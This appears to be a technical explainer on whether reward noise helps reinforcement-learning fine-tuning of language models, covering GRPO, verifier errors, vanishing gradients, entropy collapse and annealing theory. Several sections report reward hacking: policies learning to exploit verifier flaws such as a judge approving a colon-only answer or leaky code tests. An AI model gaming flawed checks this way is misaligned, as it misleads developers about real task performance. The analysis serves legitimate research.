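# When reward noise helps language model fine-tuning escape poor local optima

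## What is reward noise, and why might it help?

Reward noise is error or randomness in the scores a model learns from during reinforcement learning. In this kind of machine learning, a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Developers use it late in building large language models, after the model has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A further round of training, called fine-tuning, makes the model better at something narrower, such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs that run. The scores used in this round are often wrong, usually because the checking is imperfect. Some researchers also add randomness to the scores on purpose, hoping it will help training escape a mediocre solution.

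### How rewards change a language model

In reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it might give to a prompt. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) describes one round of training as four steps. The policy produces several responses to the same prompt, something scores each one, the algorithm compares each score with the group's other scores, and an update makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

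In many current systems, an automatic check gives a score of 1 or 0. A program compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the generated code against tests. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the program or model that does the checking is the verifier. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

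Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that the expected reward rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward scales the step in that direction. The formula uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ to turn a sum over every possible response, which is too large to compute, into an average over responses the model produces. A handful of samples can estimate that average.

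With few samples, the gradient estimate varies widely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the standard remedy of subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt, from every reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all responses add up to one, so pushing every response equally cancels out on average. The reward minus its baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response did than usual.

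*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the version of this calculation that most of the experiments on reward noise use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. GRPO drops that network and uses the group itself. For $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

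$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the response receives that same value.

If four of eight responses to a problem are correct, the rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets −1. If only one of the eight is correct, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33, so the correct response gets about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives rare successes a large advantage. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, even if the problem is hard or instructive.

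Clipping is one of two further devices that limit how far the policy moves. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. For each token, clipping takes the ratio of its probability under the policy being updated to its probability under the policy that produced the response. Once that ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the advantage favours, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. Without such a limit, repeated steps on the same batch of responses often change the policy so much that performance collapses.

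The KL penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, subtracted from the objective. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. *DeepSeekMath* set the multiple at 0.04, but many RLVR systems now leave the penalty out.

### Three kinds of reward noise

The reward in these formulas is whatever number the scoring program returns. Reward noise is the difference between that number and the one a perfect check would give. People use the term for three different things.

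Some reward noise is deliberate. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a small random number to each reward before GRPO computes the advantages, so one correct response might score 1.03 and another 0.96. The added numbers have a mean of zero, so on average they don't raise or lower any response's reward.

A cruder kind of noise flips rewards at random, so that with some fixed probability a wrong response receives the reward (a false positive) or a correct one doesn't (a false negative). Rad and colleagues model an unreliable verifier this way, with a separate rate for each error. If a tenth of wrong responses pass and a fifth of correct ones fail, wrong responses earn 0.1 on average and correct ones earn 0.8.

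Flipping one reward changes the advantage of every response in the group. In the example with four correct responses out of eight, if the verifier accepts one of the wrong ones, the rewards become five 1s and three 0s, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. The wrongly accepted response and the four correct ones each get an advantage of +0.77, whereas the correct ones would have had +1 without the flip. The three remaining wrong responses drop from −1 to −1.29.

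The third kind of error comes from a verifier or reward model that repeatedly makes the same mistake. For example, a checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, collects many such cases. One mathematics checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger, and some language models used as judges will approve a response containing only a colon. Program tests also make errors, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training runs with weak tests, in which 8.82% of responses earned a reward through gaps in the tests. Nearly half of those were genuinely wrong code. They clustered on particular tasks, which could be identified in advance by inspecting the tests.

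### Fresh noise and persistent error

The most important property of a reward error for training is whether it recurs. Fresh noise is a random error drawn independently each time a response is scored, while a persistent error recurs whenever the same response, or the same kind of response, is scored.

Fresh noise averages out, and for zero-mean noise the algebra is short. Add an independent random number $\varepsilon$ with mean zero to the reward, and the policy gradient becomes

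$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

because $\varepsilon$ is as likely to strengthen the push on any given response as to weaken it. Individual updates become more erratic, but their average direction is the same. Random flips do change the average. In the example above they shrink the gap between correct and wrong responses from 1 to 0.7, so the signal is weaker but still points the right way. GRPO complicates both results somewhat, since noise also alters the standard deviation by which it divides.

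A persistent error does not average out, however many responses the model samples. If the checker always rejects the correct answer "0.5", every update that involves such an answer pushes the policy away from decimals. This is harmless, since the model may just learn to write fractions. It is much worse for a judge to approve a response that is only a colon, because the model can then learn to output a colon instead of solving the problem.

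Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a set of controlled experiments on faulty verifiers. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, so its rates stay constant throughout training. They call an error systematic if its probability also depends on other features of the prompt or response, so its rates can rise or fall as the policy changes. A verifier that wrongly accepts 2% of responses at the start of training may accept far more once the policy has shifted towards the kind of response it wrongly accepts. An error rate measured before training therefore does not reliably predict how much harm a persistent error will do.

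Calling reward errors "random" can mislead, because errors that arise at random can still persist. If someone compiling an answer key makes random typing mistakes, each mistake stays in the key, and a model that sees the problem again gets the same wrong reward. Such errors are hard to exploit because a mistake in one problem gives no clue to the next. A policy can gain much more from an error that rewards a habit it can use on every problem, such as opening with a particular phrase.

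### The hope and the worry

The hope that noise might help comes from an analogy with metalworking. Annealing a piece of metal means heating it so that its atoms can move out of a poor arrangement, then cooling it slowly so that they settle into a better one. Simulated annealing is a search method built on the same idea. The program makes small random changes to a candidate solution and keeps those that improve it, but it sometimes keeps a change that makes the solution worse. A setting called the temperature controls how often this happens, and the program lowers it on a schedule. This lets the search escape poor local optima early on and later settle in whatever good one it has found. Mathematicians have proved that the method works under certain conditions, including very slow cooling.

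A language model could get stuck in a similar way. Imagine one that answers arithmetic problems in a single line and gets 60% of them right. Writing out every step would eventually raise that to 90%, but at first the model would write the steps badly and score 40%. Every small change in that direction lowers the reward, so the gradient points back to the single line. The model is at a local optimum, where no small change improves it although a better policy exists. An occasional undeserved reward for a clumsy step-by-step answer might keep the model writing out steps long enough to get better at it. Wei and colleagues say they add noise partly to escape local optima, as do Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, which deals with reinforcement learning in general.

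The idea predates its use on language models and was inspired partly by psychology. In *Learning in noise*, Gureckis and Love (2009) gave people a task in which the option that paid best in the short run was the worst in the long run. Noise in the cues that showed the task's current state badly hurt people's ability to find the best strategy, more than a similar amount of noise in the rewards did. In some conditions, a little noise in the rewards improved performance, apparently by encouraging people to explore, but a lot of it obscured the signal.

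Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019) took up this result in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They addressed a problem they called the "Boring Areas Trap". Suppose one action gives a high but erratic reward on average, while another always gives zero. A run of low rewards can push the first action's estimate below the second's. The learner then switches to the second action, whose reward never varies, and stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

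Their remedy was to add noise mainly where rewards vary least. The program sorts past rewards into bins and measures the standard deviation $S_b$ in each. It then adds zero-mean noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{S_{\max}^2 - S_b^2}$, where $S_{\max}$ is the largest $S_b$, so that every bin ends up about equally noisy. They tested this on a choice between two slot-machine arms, one paying 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5 and the other always paying 0. All 100 learners without the added noise began with correct estimates but eventually settled on the arm that paid 0. Most learners with the added noise chose the better arm.

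In a driving simulator, adaptive noise also lengthened the car's runs, whereas equal noise everywhere shortened them. The improvement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the measure was the longest of the last twenty drives, and a more erratic driver can score well on that without being better on average. The failure of uniform noise still matters, since adding the same amount of noise to every reward is the simplest thing to try. The mechanism also doesn't carry over directly to language models. The trap depends on a stored estimate that becomes outdated when the learner stops trying an action, but GRPO computes a new baseline from every group instead of storing such estimates.

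Reward errors can also do harm. As in any optimisation, training raises the reward that the program returns, which may not be the reward the designer intended. A systematic gap between the two is a misspecification, and an optimiser cannot distinguish a reward earned through that gap from one earned by solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. Within a single update, an undeserved reward that moves the policy out of a poor habit looks the same as one that starts a worse habit. When do reward errors help a language model escape a poor local optimum, and when do they only slow its learning or teach it to exploit the errors?

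## How does fine-tuning get stuck?

When the reward stops rising long before a model has mastered its task, researchers often say that training has reached a local optimum. They use the term for at least four conditions, only one of which is the kind of local optimum that simulated annealing is designed to escape.

### Four ways of being stuck

A true local optimum has a barrier around it, so that moving towards the better policy first lowers the reward. The model that answers arithmetic problems in a single line is in this position. Suppose it writes out its steps with probability $s$ and gets those answers right with probability $q$. Its expected reward is

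$$(1-s)\cdot 0.6 + s\,q$$

While $q$ is 0.4, raising $s$ lowers the reward, so the gradient pushes $s$ down. Practice would raise $q$, but the gradient with respect to $q$ is $s$, which is tiny if the model rarely writes steps. To escape, the model must either be pushed through a period of lower reward or be trained on demonstrations that move it to where raising $s$ increases the reward.

Barriers like this exist because the same parameters determine the probability of every response. If training could adjust each response's probability separately, it could make the correct step-by-step answers more likely without making the clumsy wrong ones more likely too. Moving probability from any response to a better one would then immediately raise the expected reward, so there would be no barriers.

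A plateau also has no barrier, but the upward slope is so slight that training barely moves, usually because almost all the model's responses earn the same reward. The remedy is more contrast between rewards, which can come from a starting model that succeeds more often or from a reward that separates good attempts from bad ones.

A policy may also converge on one mediocre kind of answer. It puts nearly all its probability on responses that earn a reward of, say, 0.8, and rarely samples those that earn 1. The gradient is then as weak as on a plateau, but in this case training caused the weakness. Preventing this requires intervening earlier, either by changing how strongly each update concentrates probability or by no longer rewarding the mediocre answer.

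Finally, the model may never sample the good answer. Rewards apply only to sampled responses, so no change to the reward, random or otherwise, can favour that answer directly. The model needs new information, such as demonstrations, hints or easier problems of the same type.

### Why the gradient vanishes

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound that explains most plateaus. Write $V(x;\theta)$ for the expected reward on prompt $x$. Then

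$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) \rVert \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma \cdot \operatorname{std}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the response in tokens and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The average reward does not appear in the bound. A model whose responses all score 0.2 has as little gradient as one whose responses all score 1, because in both cases no response does better than the average. The same holds for PPO.

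If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is about 0.03. In the simplest policy, where a single parameter sets the success probability $p$ through a logistic curve, the gradient of the expected reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.001 here, compared with 0.25 at even odds. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation offsets little of that difference. With eight responses per group, more than 99% of the groups for that problem contain no success and contribute nothing. In the rest, the division roughly triples the successful response's advantage, from 0.875 to 2.65.

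To see how common the problem was, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5-base, both tiny by current standards, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had rewards that were low on average and barely varied. Reinforcement learning changed the reward on these prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the size of the change had a correlation of 0.48 with the reward's initial standard deviation, compared with only 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on correct examples.

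Poor exploration could have produced the same pattern, since a model that samples too few responses gets a bad estimate of the gradient. To rule this out, the researchers used classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its guesses over several labels, then for some examples rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as $1/\operatorname{std}^2$ in reinforcement learning, but only as $\ln(1/\operatorname{std})$ in supervised training. Ignoring constants, these are roughly 1,000 and 3.5 for the problem with one success in a thousand.

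They also tried the usual remedies on NarrativeQA, with three settings of each:

| Change to training | Average reward on training prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate (best of three) | 0.053 |
| Higher sampling temperature (best of three) | 0.077 |
| Entropy bonus (best of three) | 0.080 |
| Supervised phase first | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate scales up every prompt's contribution equally, so prompts with little or no gradient still contribute very little compared with the others. A higher temperature, or a bonus for spreading probability over more responses, can give these prompts a gradient, but there are so many possible responses that it seldom points towards the good ones.

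The supervised phase can be short. After one with labels for 1% of the prompts and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised phase. But too much supervised training does harm. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares models trained for 1 to 5.8 passes through the supervised data. By one measure, the one-pass model's token entropy was 4.3 times that of the most heavily trained model after 10 steps of GRPO, and 12.3 times after 400. The heavily trained model became less and less likely to sample correct solutions, so its rewards stopped varying and the gradient disappeared.

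### Why an inaccurate reward can teach faster

The bound on the gradient does not by itself show that training must be slow, since a weak gradient could strengthen after a few steps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ruled this out for the idealised case of very small steps and exact gradients. They showed that when the rewards barely vary, the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient, so it cannot recover quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

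$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the policy at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks the better of two responses higher. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three responses of rising quality at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them perfectly, but a policy learns almost nothing from such small gaps. A second model that scores them at 0.1, 0 and 1 has the two worst responses in the wrong order, yet it pushes the policy strongly towards the best one. Razin and colleagues proved that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes improvement arbitrarily slow, and an almost wholly inaccurate one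 that makes it fast. This is an existence result, so it gives no reason to prefer inaccurate reward models in general.

Their main experiment fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a strong existing reward model as the true reward, in place of human preferences. They trained five imperfect reward models to imitate it and made a sixth by compressing the true reward's differences without changing its rankings. On a common scale, the imperfect models had variances from 0.31 to 0.63, compared with 0.26 for the true reward and 0.11 for the compressed version. The imperfect models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly.

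The compressed reward was perfectly accurate, but it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the imperfect models even beat training on the true reward. This advantage didn't last, because with longer training the policy began to exploit the imperfect models' errors. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general, because it comes from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be both accurate and flat.

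Reward variance in these results measures how much a fixed reward function's values differ between responses. Fresh noise does not increase it. Two equally wrong responses may happen to score 0.03 and −0.04, but their average scores are still the same. Wei and colleagues nevertheless argue that added noise raises reward variance and so reduces the lower bound on training time. Even if noise did raise the variance, a smaller lower bound would not guarantee faster training. A persistent error changes a response's average score, so it can widen the gaps between responses. The imperfect reward models that led to faster training had persistent errors.

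### Settling on a mediocre answer

A good start can also lead to a stall. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a policy in which each response has its own adjustable score, called a logit, which the softmax function converts into a probability. With exact gradients, the logit of response $y$ grows at the rate

$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]\big)$$

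so a response gains from being common as well as from being good. Suppose the best response earns 1 and has probability 0.001, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has probability 0.3, and all others earn −1. The average reward is about −0.46. The best response has the larger advantage, 1.46 against 1.26, but the logit of the mediocre one grows about 260 times as fast.

If the best response is rare enough at the start, its probability falls until the policy puts almost all its probability on the mediocre response, where the gradient nearly vanishes. Escape then takes time of at least order $\pi_0^{-14/13}$, where $\pi_0$ is the best response's initial probability. If the mediocre response had earned the minimum reward, all of training would have taken time of at most order $\pi_0^{-1}$. The exponents are close, so the guaranteed difference is modest unless the best response is extremely rare. Simulations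 by Shang and colleagues show long stalls that grow longer as $\pi_0$ shrinks.

This model has no barrier, since the best response has a positive advantage throughout. Barriers can appear when responses share features. Shang and colleagues proved that the policy may never reach the best response if the mediocre response's features point away from those of the best one, so that encouraging one discourages the other.

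In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if both were satisfied. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, presumably because responses that satisfied both constraints were too rare to learn from.

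Probability also concentrates among answers that are all correct. Rad and colleagues sort the responses to a prompt into modes, which are recurring ways of solving it or getting it wrong, and model GRPO's average effect on their probabilities. In this model, as long as the verifier does better than chance, the correct mode that is most likely at the start ends up with all the probability, even though every correct mode earns the same reward. Accuracy on that prompt does not suffer, but the language model loses its other methods, including any that might have worked better on harder problems.

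In real training runs, this narrowing appears as entropy collapse, in which policy entropy falls close to zero early and progress stops. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as premature convergence to a local optimum and traces it to the ordinary policy-gradient update. Rewarding a token that is already likely sharpens the distribution, while rewarding an unlikely one flattens it. A capable model finds most of its successes among likely tokens, so the distribution usually sharpens overall. Part of the collapse they observed came from rounding to a 16-bit number format, which made the computed probability ratios too large, so clipping cut off increases for unlikely tokens too soon. Using full precision for these numbers fixes that.

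He, Liu and colleagues found in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) that runs that lose entropy quickly tend to end up with worse test results. A direct test gave little support to the idea that low entropy causes the stall. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Jia, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B three times, adding an entropy bonus during the first 500 steps of two runs. Both bonuses raised entropy, but once the researchers removed them, accuracy returned to the path of the ordinary run and levelled off no higher. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training agents for long research tasks, accordingly treats falling entropy as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising.

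Changing how the reward is divided did help Jia and colleagues. In GRPO, the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses is largest when one or seven out of eight responses are correct, so it pushes hard even on problems the model has nearly mastered. Their method, reward budgeting, divides a fixed total reward among each prompt's correct responses, which weakens the push as correct responses become more common. It raised GRPO's average score on five benchmarks from 59.9% to 66.5%, while entropy was mostly lower than in the ordinary runs. Some of the benchmarks are small (one has 30 problems), but the average rose in all twelve combinations of training method and model they tried.

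### Answers that never appear

In the model of Rad et al., a mode that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Softmax never assigns exactly zero, but a small enough probability has the same effect. If a correct approach has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response, a run that samples 8,000 responses to that problem has less than a 1% chance of producing it even once. Rad et al.'s result treats each prompt in isolation, and training on related problems may make the missing approach more likely. But developers often drop such problems before that can happen. He et al., for example, removed every problem that the starting model always failed, along with those it always solved.

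Training on such problems can harm the model as well as waste computation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on a code-editing task that the model almost never solved. The model's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. In nearly every group, all responses received a reward of zero, so the drift must have come from the few other groups or from other terms in the objective, and there were too few successes to counteract it.

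A policy that has already found good answers can lose them in a similar way. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) studied simulated auctions, where the reward jumps at a threshold much as it does in a pass-or-fail check. A rival always bids 5. Lower bids lose and earn nothing, and winning bids cost more the higher they are, so the best bid is just above 5. As the learner approaches that bid, an update based on a limited random sample can overshoot and put most of its bids below 5. Nearly every return is then zero, which gives the learner almost no signal to raise its bids again.

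With one learning rate, all three runs of an actor-critic method, which trains a second network to estimate future rewards, improved substantially, then fell to almost nothing for the rest of training. Kumar and colleagues also tested a simpler method without the second network, and limiting the size of each update prevented the collapse at every setting they tried. Some actor-critic runs still failed with the limit. In a repeat of one of the original actor-critic runs, without the limit, the second network assigned higher values to losing bids than to winning ones near the collapse, an error that smaller updates cannot correct. Language models may be less prone to this, since GRPO uses no such network and clipping discourages large changes. Still, randomness in the updates helped cause the stall in these auctions.

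### Is there a barrier for noise to cross?

None of the language-model experiments measured a barrier directly. Most successful remedies changed the average direction of training without adding randomness. The gain from reward budgeting shows that ordinary GRPO can stop well short of what the same model can reach, although this doesn't rule out a barrier around the point where it stops. Some barriers probably exist, because real models share parameters between responses.

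Fresh reward noise is poorly suited to the other three conditions. On a plateau, it moves the parameters at random, and few of those moves will help because there are so many possible directions. It cannot reward an answer that never appears. It also has little effect once a policy has settled on one kind of answer. If 999 responses in 1,000 are of the same kind, a random reward almost always lands on that kind, and making it slightly more or less likely changes little. In Rad and colleagues' model, random fluctuations likewise shrink toward zero as the policy approaches certainty, and noisy rewards change the size of the fluctuations but not this pattern.

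Noise is therefore most likely to help the policy cross a barrier early in fine-tuning, while the policy still samples several kinds of answer. Even then, the time needed to cross rises steeply with the barrier's height.

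## What do the theorems on annealing and Langevin dynamics guarantee?

Mathematicians have studied how noise helps a search cross barriers in two main settings. Simulated annealing moves between separate candidate solutions, while Langevin dynamics adds random motion to gradient ascent, which is closer to how a neural network trains. Proofs in both settings show that the right noise eventually leads to the best solution from any starting point. Their value for fine-tuning depends on how long this takes and what kind of noise they require. Most of this work minimises a loss, which is equivalent to maximising a reward with the sign reversed.

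### The annealing procedure

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed simulated annealing in 1983, as did Černý in 1985. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, in *Simulated Annealing*, describe it for a finite set of solutions, each with a list of neighbours that differ from it slightly. At every step, the program picks a random neighbour $j$ of the current solution $i$ and compares their rewards, $R(j)$ and $R(i)$. If the neighbour is at least as good, the program moves to it. If the neighbour is worse, the program still moves with probability

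$$e^{-(R(i)-R(j))/T}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. It then lowers $T$ according to a schedule and repeats. At $T = 0.1$, the program accepts a change that costs 0.05 of reward about 61% of the time. At $T = 0.01$, it accepts the same change less than 1% of the time.

Suppose for a moment that $T$ stays fixed, that the program can get from any solution to any other, and that it proposes each move as readily as the reverse move. The share of time it spends at solution $i$ then approaches the Gibbs distribution,

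$$\pi_T(i) = \frac{e^{R(i)/T}}{Z_T}$$

where $Z_T$ makes the shares add up to one. At $T = 0.1$, a solution worth 0.9 gets 20 times as much time as one worth 0.6, and at $T = 0.03$ it gets 22,000 times as much. The number of solutions matters too. If a million solutions earn 0.6 for every one that earns 0.9, the program spends most of its time on the worse ones until $T$ falls below about 0.022.

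A low temperature therefore favours the right answer, but it also makes the program reject nearly every step to a worse one, so the program can take a very long time to approach the Gibbs distribution from a poor start. Starting hot and cooling slowly is meant to keep the program close to that distribution as the temperature falls.

### How slowly must the temperature fall?

Geman and Geman (1984), in *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images*, proved what they believed to be the first theorem on this question. Their program restored damaged images by changing one pixel or edge at a time. The probability that it finds a best image approaches one if the temperature tends to zero but never falls below $N\Delta/\log t$ at step $t$. Here $N$ is the number of pixels and edges, $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and worst possible values of the objective,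 and logarithms are natural throughout.

This cooling is extremely slow. With 20,000 sites and $\Delta = 1$, reaching a temperature of 0.5 would take $e^{40{,}000}$ steps, a number with more than 17,000 digits. Geman and Geman got good restorations by cooling from about 4 to about 0.5 in 300 to 1,000 passes over the image, which is too fast for the theorem to apply.

Hajek found the exact threshold in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988). It depends on the depth of the worst trap. From each solution that is not globally optimal, take the path to a global optimum that dips least below the starting reward, and record the size of that dip. The largest dip over all starting solutions is the depth $d^*$. If the temperature at step $k$ is

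$$T_k = \frac{c}{\log(1+k)}$$

then the probability of being at a global optimum tends to one if and only if $c \ge d^*$.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis give the intuition. Each attempt to leave the deepest trap succeeds with probability of about $e^{-d^*/T_k}$, which on this schedule equals $(1+k)^{-d^*/c}$. When $c \ge d^*$, these probabilities add up to infinity, so the program will get out of the trap however late it falls in. When $c$ is smaller, the sum is finite, and the program may fall in and never leave. For any other schedule that lowers the temperature steadily to zero, whether the program is sure to escape also depends on whether this sum is infinite.

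Under this schedule, reaching temperature $T$ takes $e^{c/T} - 1$ steps, so halving the temperature roughly squares the number of steps. Suppose the deepest trap has depth 0.2, like the drop from 60% to 40% in the example of the model that answers arithmetic problems in one line. The fastest cooling covered by the theorem then has $c = 0.2$. Reaching a temperature of 0.02 takes about 22,000 steps, and reaching 0.01 takes about 490 million.

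Practitioners usually cool much faster than Hajek's condition allows, often multiplying the temperature by a constant slightly below one at each stage, and the results are mixed. In the comparisons by Johnson and colleagues that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review, annealing was at best about 5% better than the leading specialised method at splitting networks into two halves, given equal time. On the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities), it beat repeated simple local search but consistently lost to the best specialised algorithm.

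Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis call the long-run guarantees for annealing "largely irrelevant" in practice, because the constants in them are often larger than the number of possible solutions. The guarantees therefore cannot show that annealing beats checking every solution in turn. For very long runs, the proven bound for a purely random walk is better than the one for annealing, if the program remembers the best solution it has visited. They also found no convincing theoretical argument for lowering the temperature rather than keeping it constant.

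The chance of escaping a trap of depth $d$ along any single path is at most about $e^{-d/T}$ at temperature $T$, but a trap with many exits can be easier to escape than this bound suggests. Hajek gives an example that combines $N$ identical three-state problems. It has $3^N$ solutions, but with a well-chosen temperature the expected time to find the best one grows only polynomially in $N$. A language model has billions of parameters, so its traps may also have many exits.

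### How long does it take to cross a barrier?

Langevin dynamics carries the same idea over to a vector of continuous parameters $\theta$. For maximising $R(\theta)$, the equation is

$$d\theta_t = \nabla R(\theta_t)\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW_t$$

The first term is gradient ascent. The second is Brownian motion, a stream of random pushes that are independent from moment to moment and equally strong in every direction. Here $T$ is the Langevin temperature, which has nothing to do with the sampling temperature that controls a model's choice of tokens. A computer approximates the equation in steps of size $\eta$:

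$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\,\nabla R(\theta_k) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\;\xi_k$$

where each $\xi_k$ is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise.

If $R$ falls steeply enough far from the origin, the process settles into a stationary distribution with density proportional to $e^{R(\theta)/T}$, the continuous version of the Gibbs distribution. An expected reward between 0 and 1 does not meet this condition. In that case $e^{R/T}$ is at least 1 everywhere, so its integral over an unbounded space is infinite and no stationary distribution exists. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, fixes this but slightly changes the objective.

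To leave a local optimum, the process must drift down to the lowest barrier and over it. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the formula for how long this takes. In one dimension, with a local optimum at $a$ and the bottom of the dip that separates it from the next optimum at $b$, the mean time is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{|R''(a)|\,R''(b)}}\;e^{h/T}, \qquad h = R(a) - R(b)$$

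Arrhenius explained the exponential factor in the nineteenth century. Eyring and Kramers worked out the factor in front of it in the 1930s and 1940, although a full proof in many dimensions came only in 2004. In many dimensions that factor also depends on the shape of the crossing point, and a broad pass takes less time to find than a narrow one. But the exponential dominates once $T$ is small. For a barrier of 0.1:

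| Langevin temperature | $h/T$ | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 0.005 | 20 | about 490 million |

The formula is exact only in the limit of low temperature, so the first row is a rough guide. The table still shows that the useful temperature range is narrow. The barrier hardly matters at a temperature of 0.05 and is practically impassable at 0.005.

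The waiting time is also close to memoryless. Berglund explains that the process makes repeated independent attempts to escape, so time already spent in the trap does not shorten the expected remaining wait. If the average escape takes 22,000 steps, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 4% chance of escaping, and if it fails, the next 1,000 steps have about the same chance.

Noise can push the process out of a good optimum as well as a poor one. If the poor optimum has reward 0.6, the good one 0.9, and the pass between them 0.5, the barrier is 0.1 for leaving the poor optimum and 0.4 for leaving the good one. At $T = 0.05$ the exponential factors in the escape times are 7.4 and about 3,000, so the process soon finds the good optimum and stays there for a long time. At $T = 0.2$ they are 1.6 and 7.4, and the process keeps returning to the poor optimum. If $T$ is too low, the process can stay stuck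 in the poor optimum.

### Guarantees for runs of finite length

Neural networks are trained for a finite number of steps, using gradients estimated from samples. *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) proves a guarantee that allows for both. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) replaces the exact gradient in the update above with an estimate and adds the same Gaussian noise.

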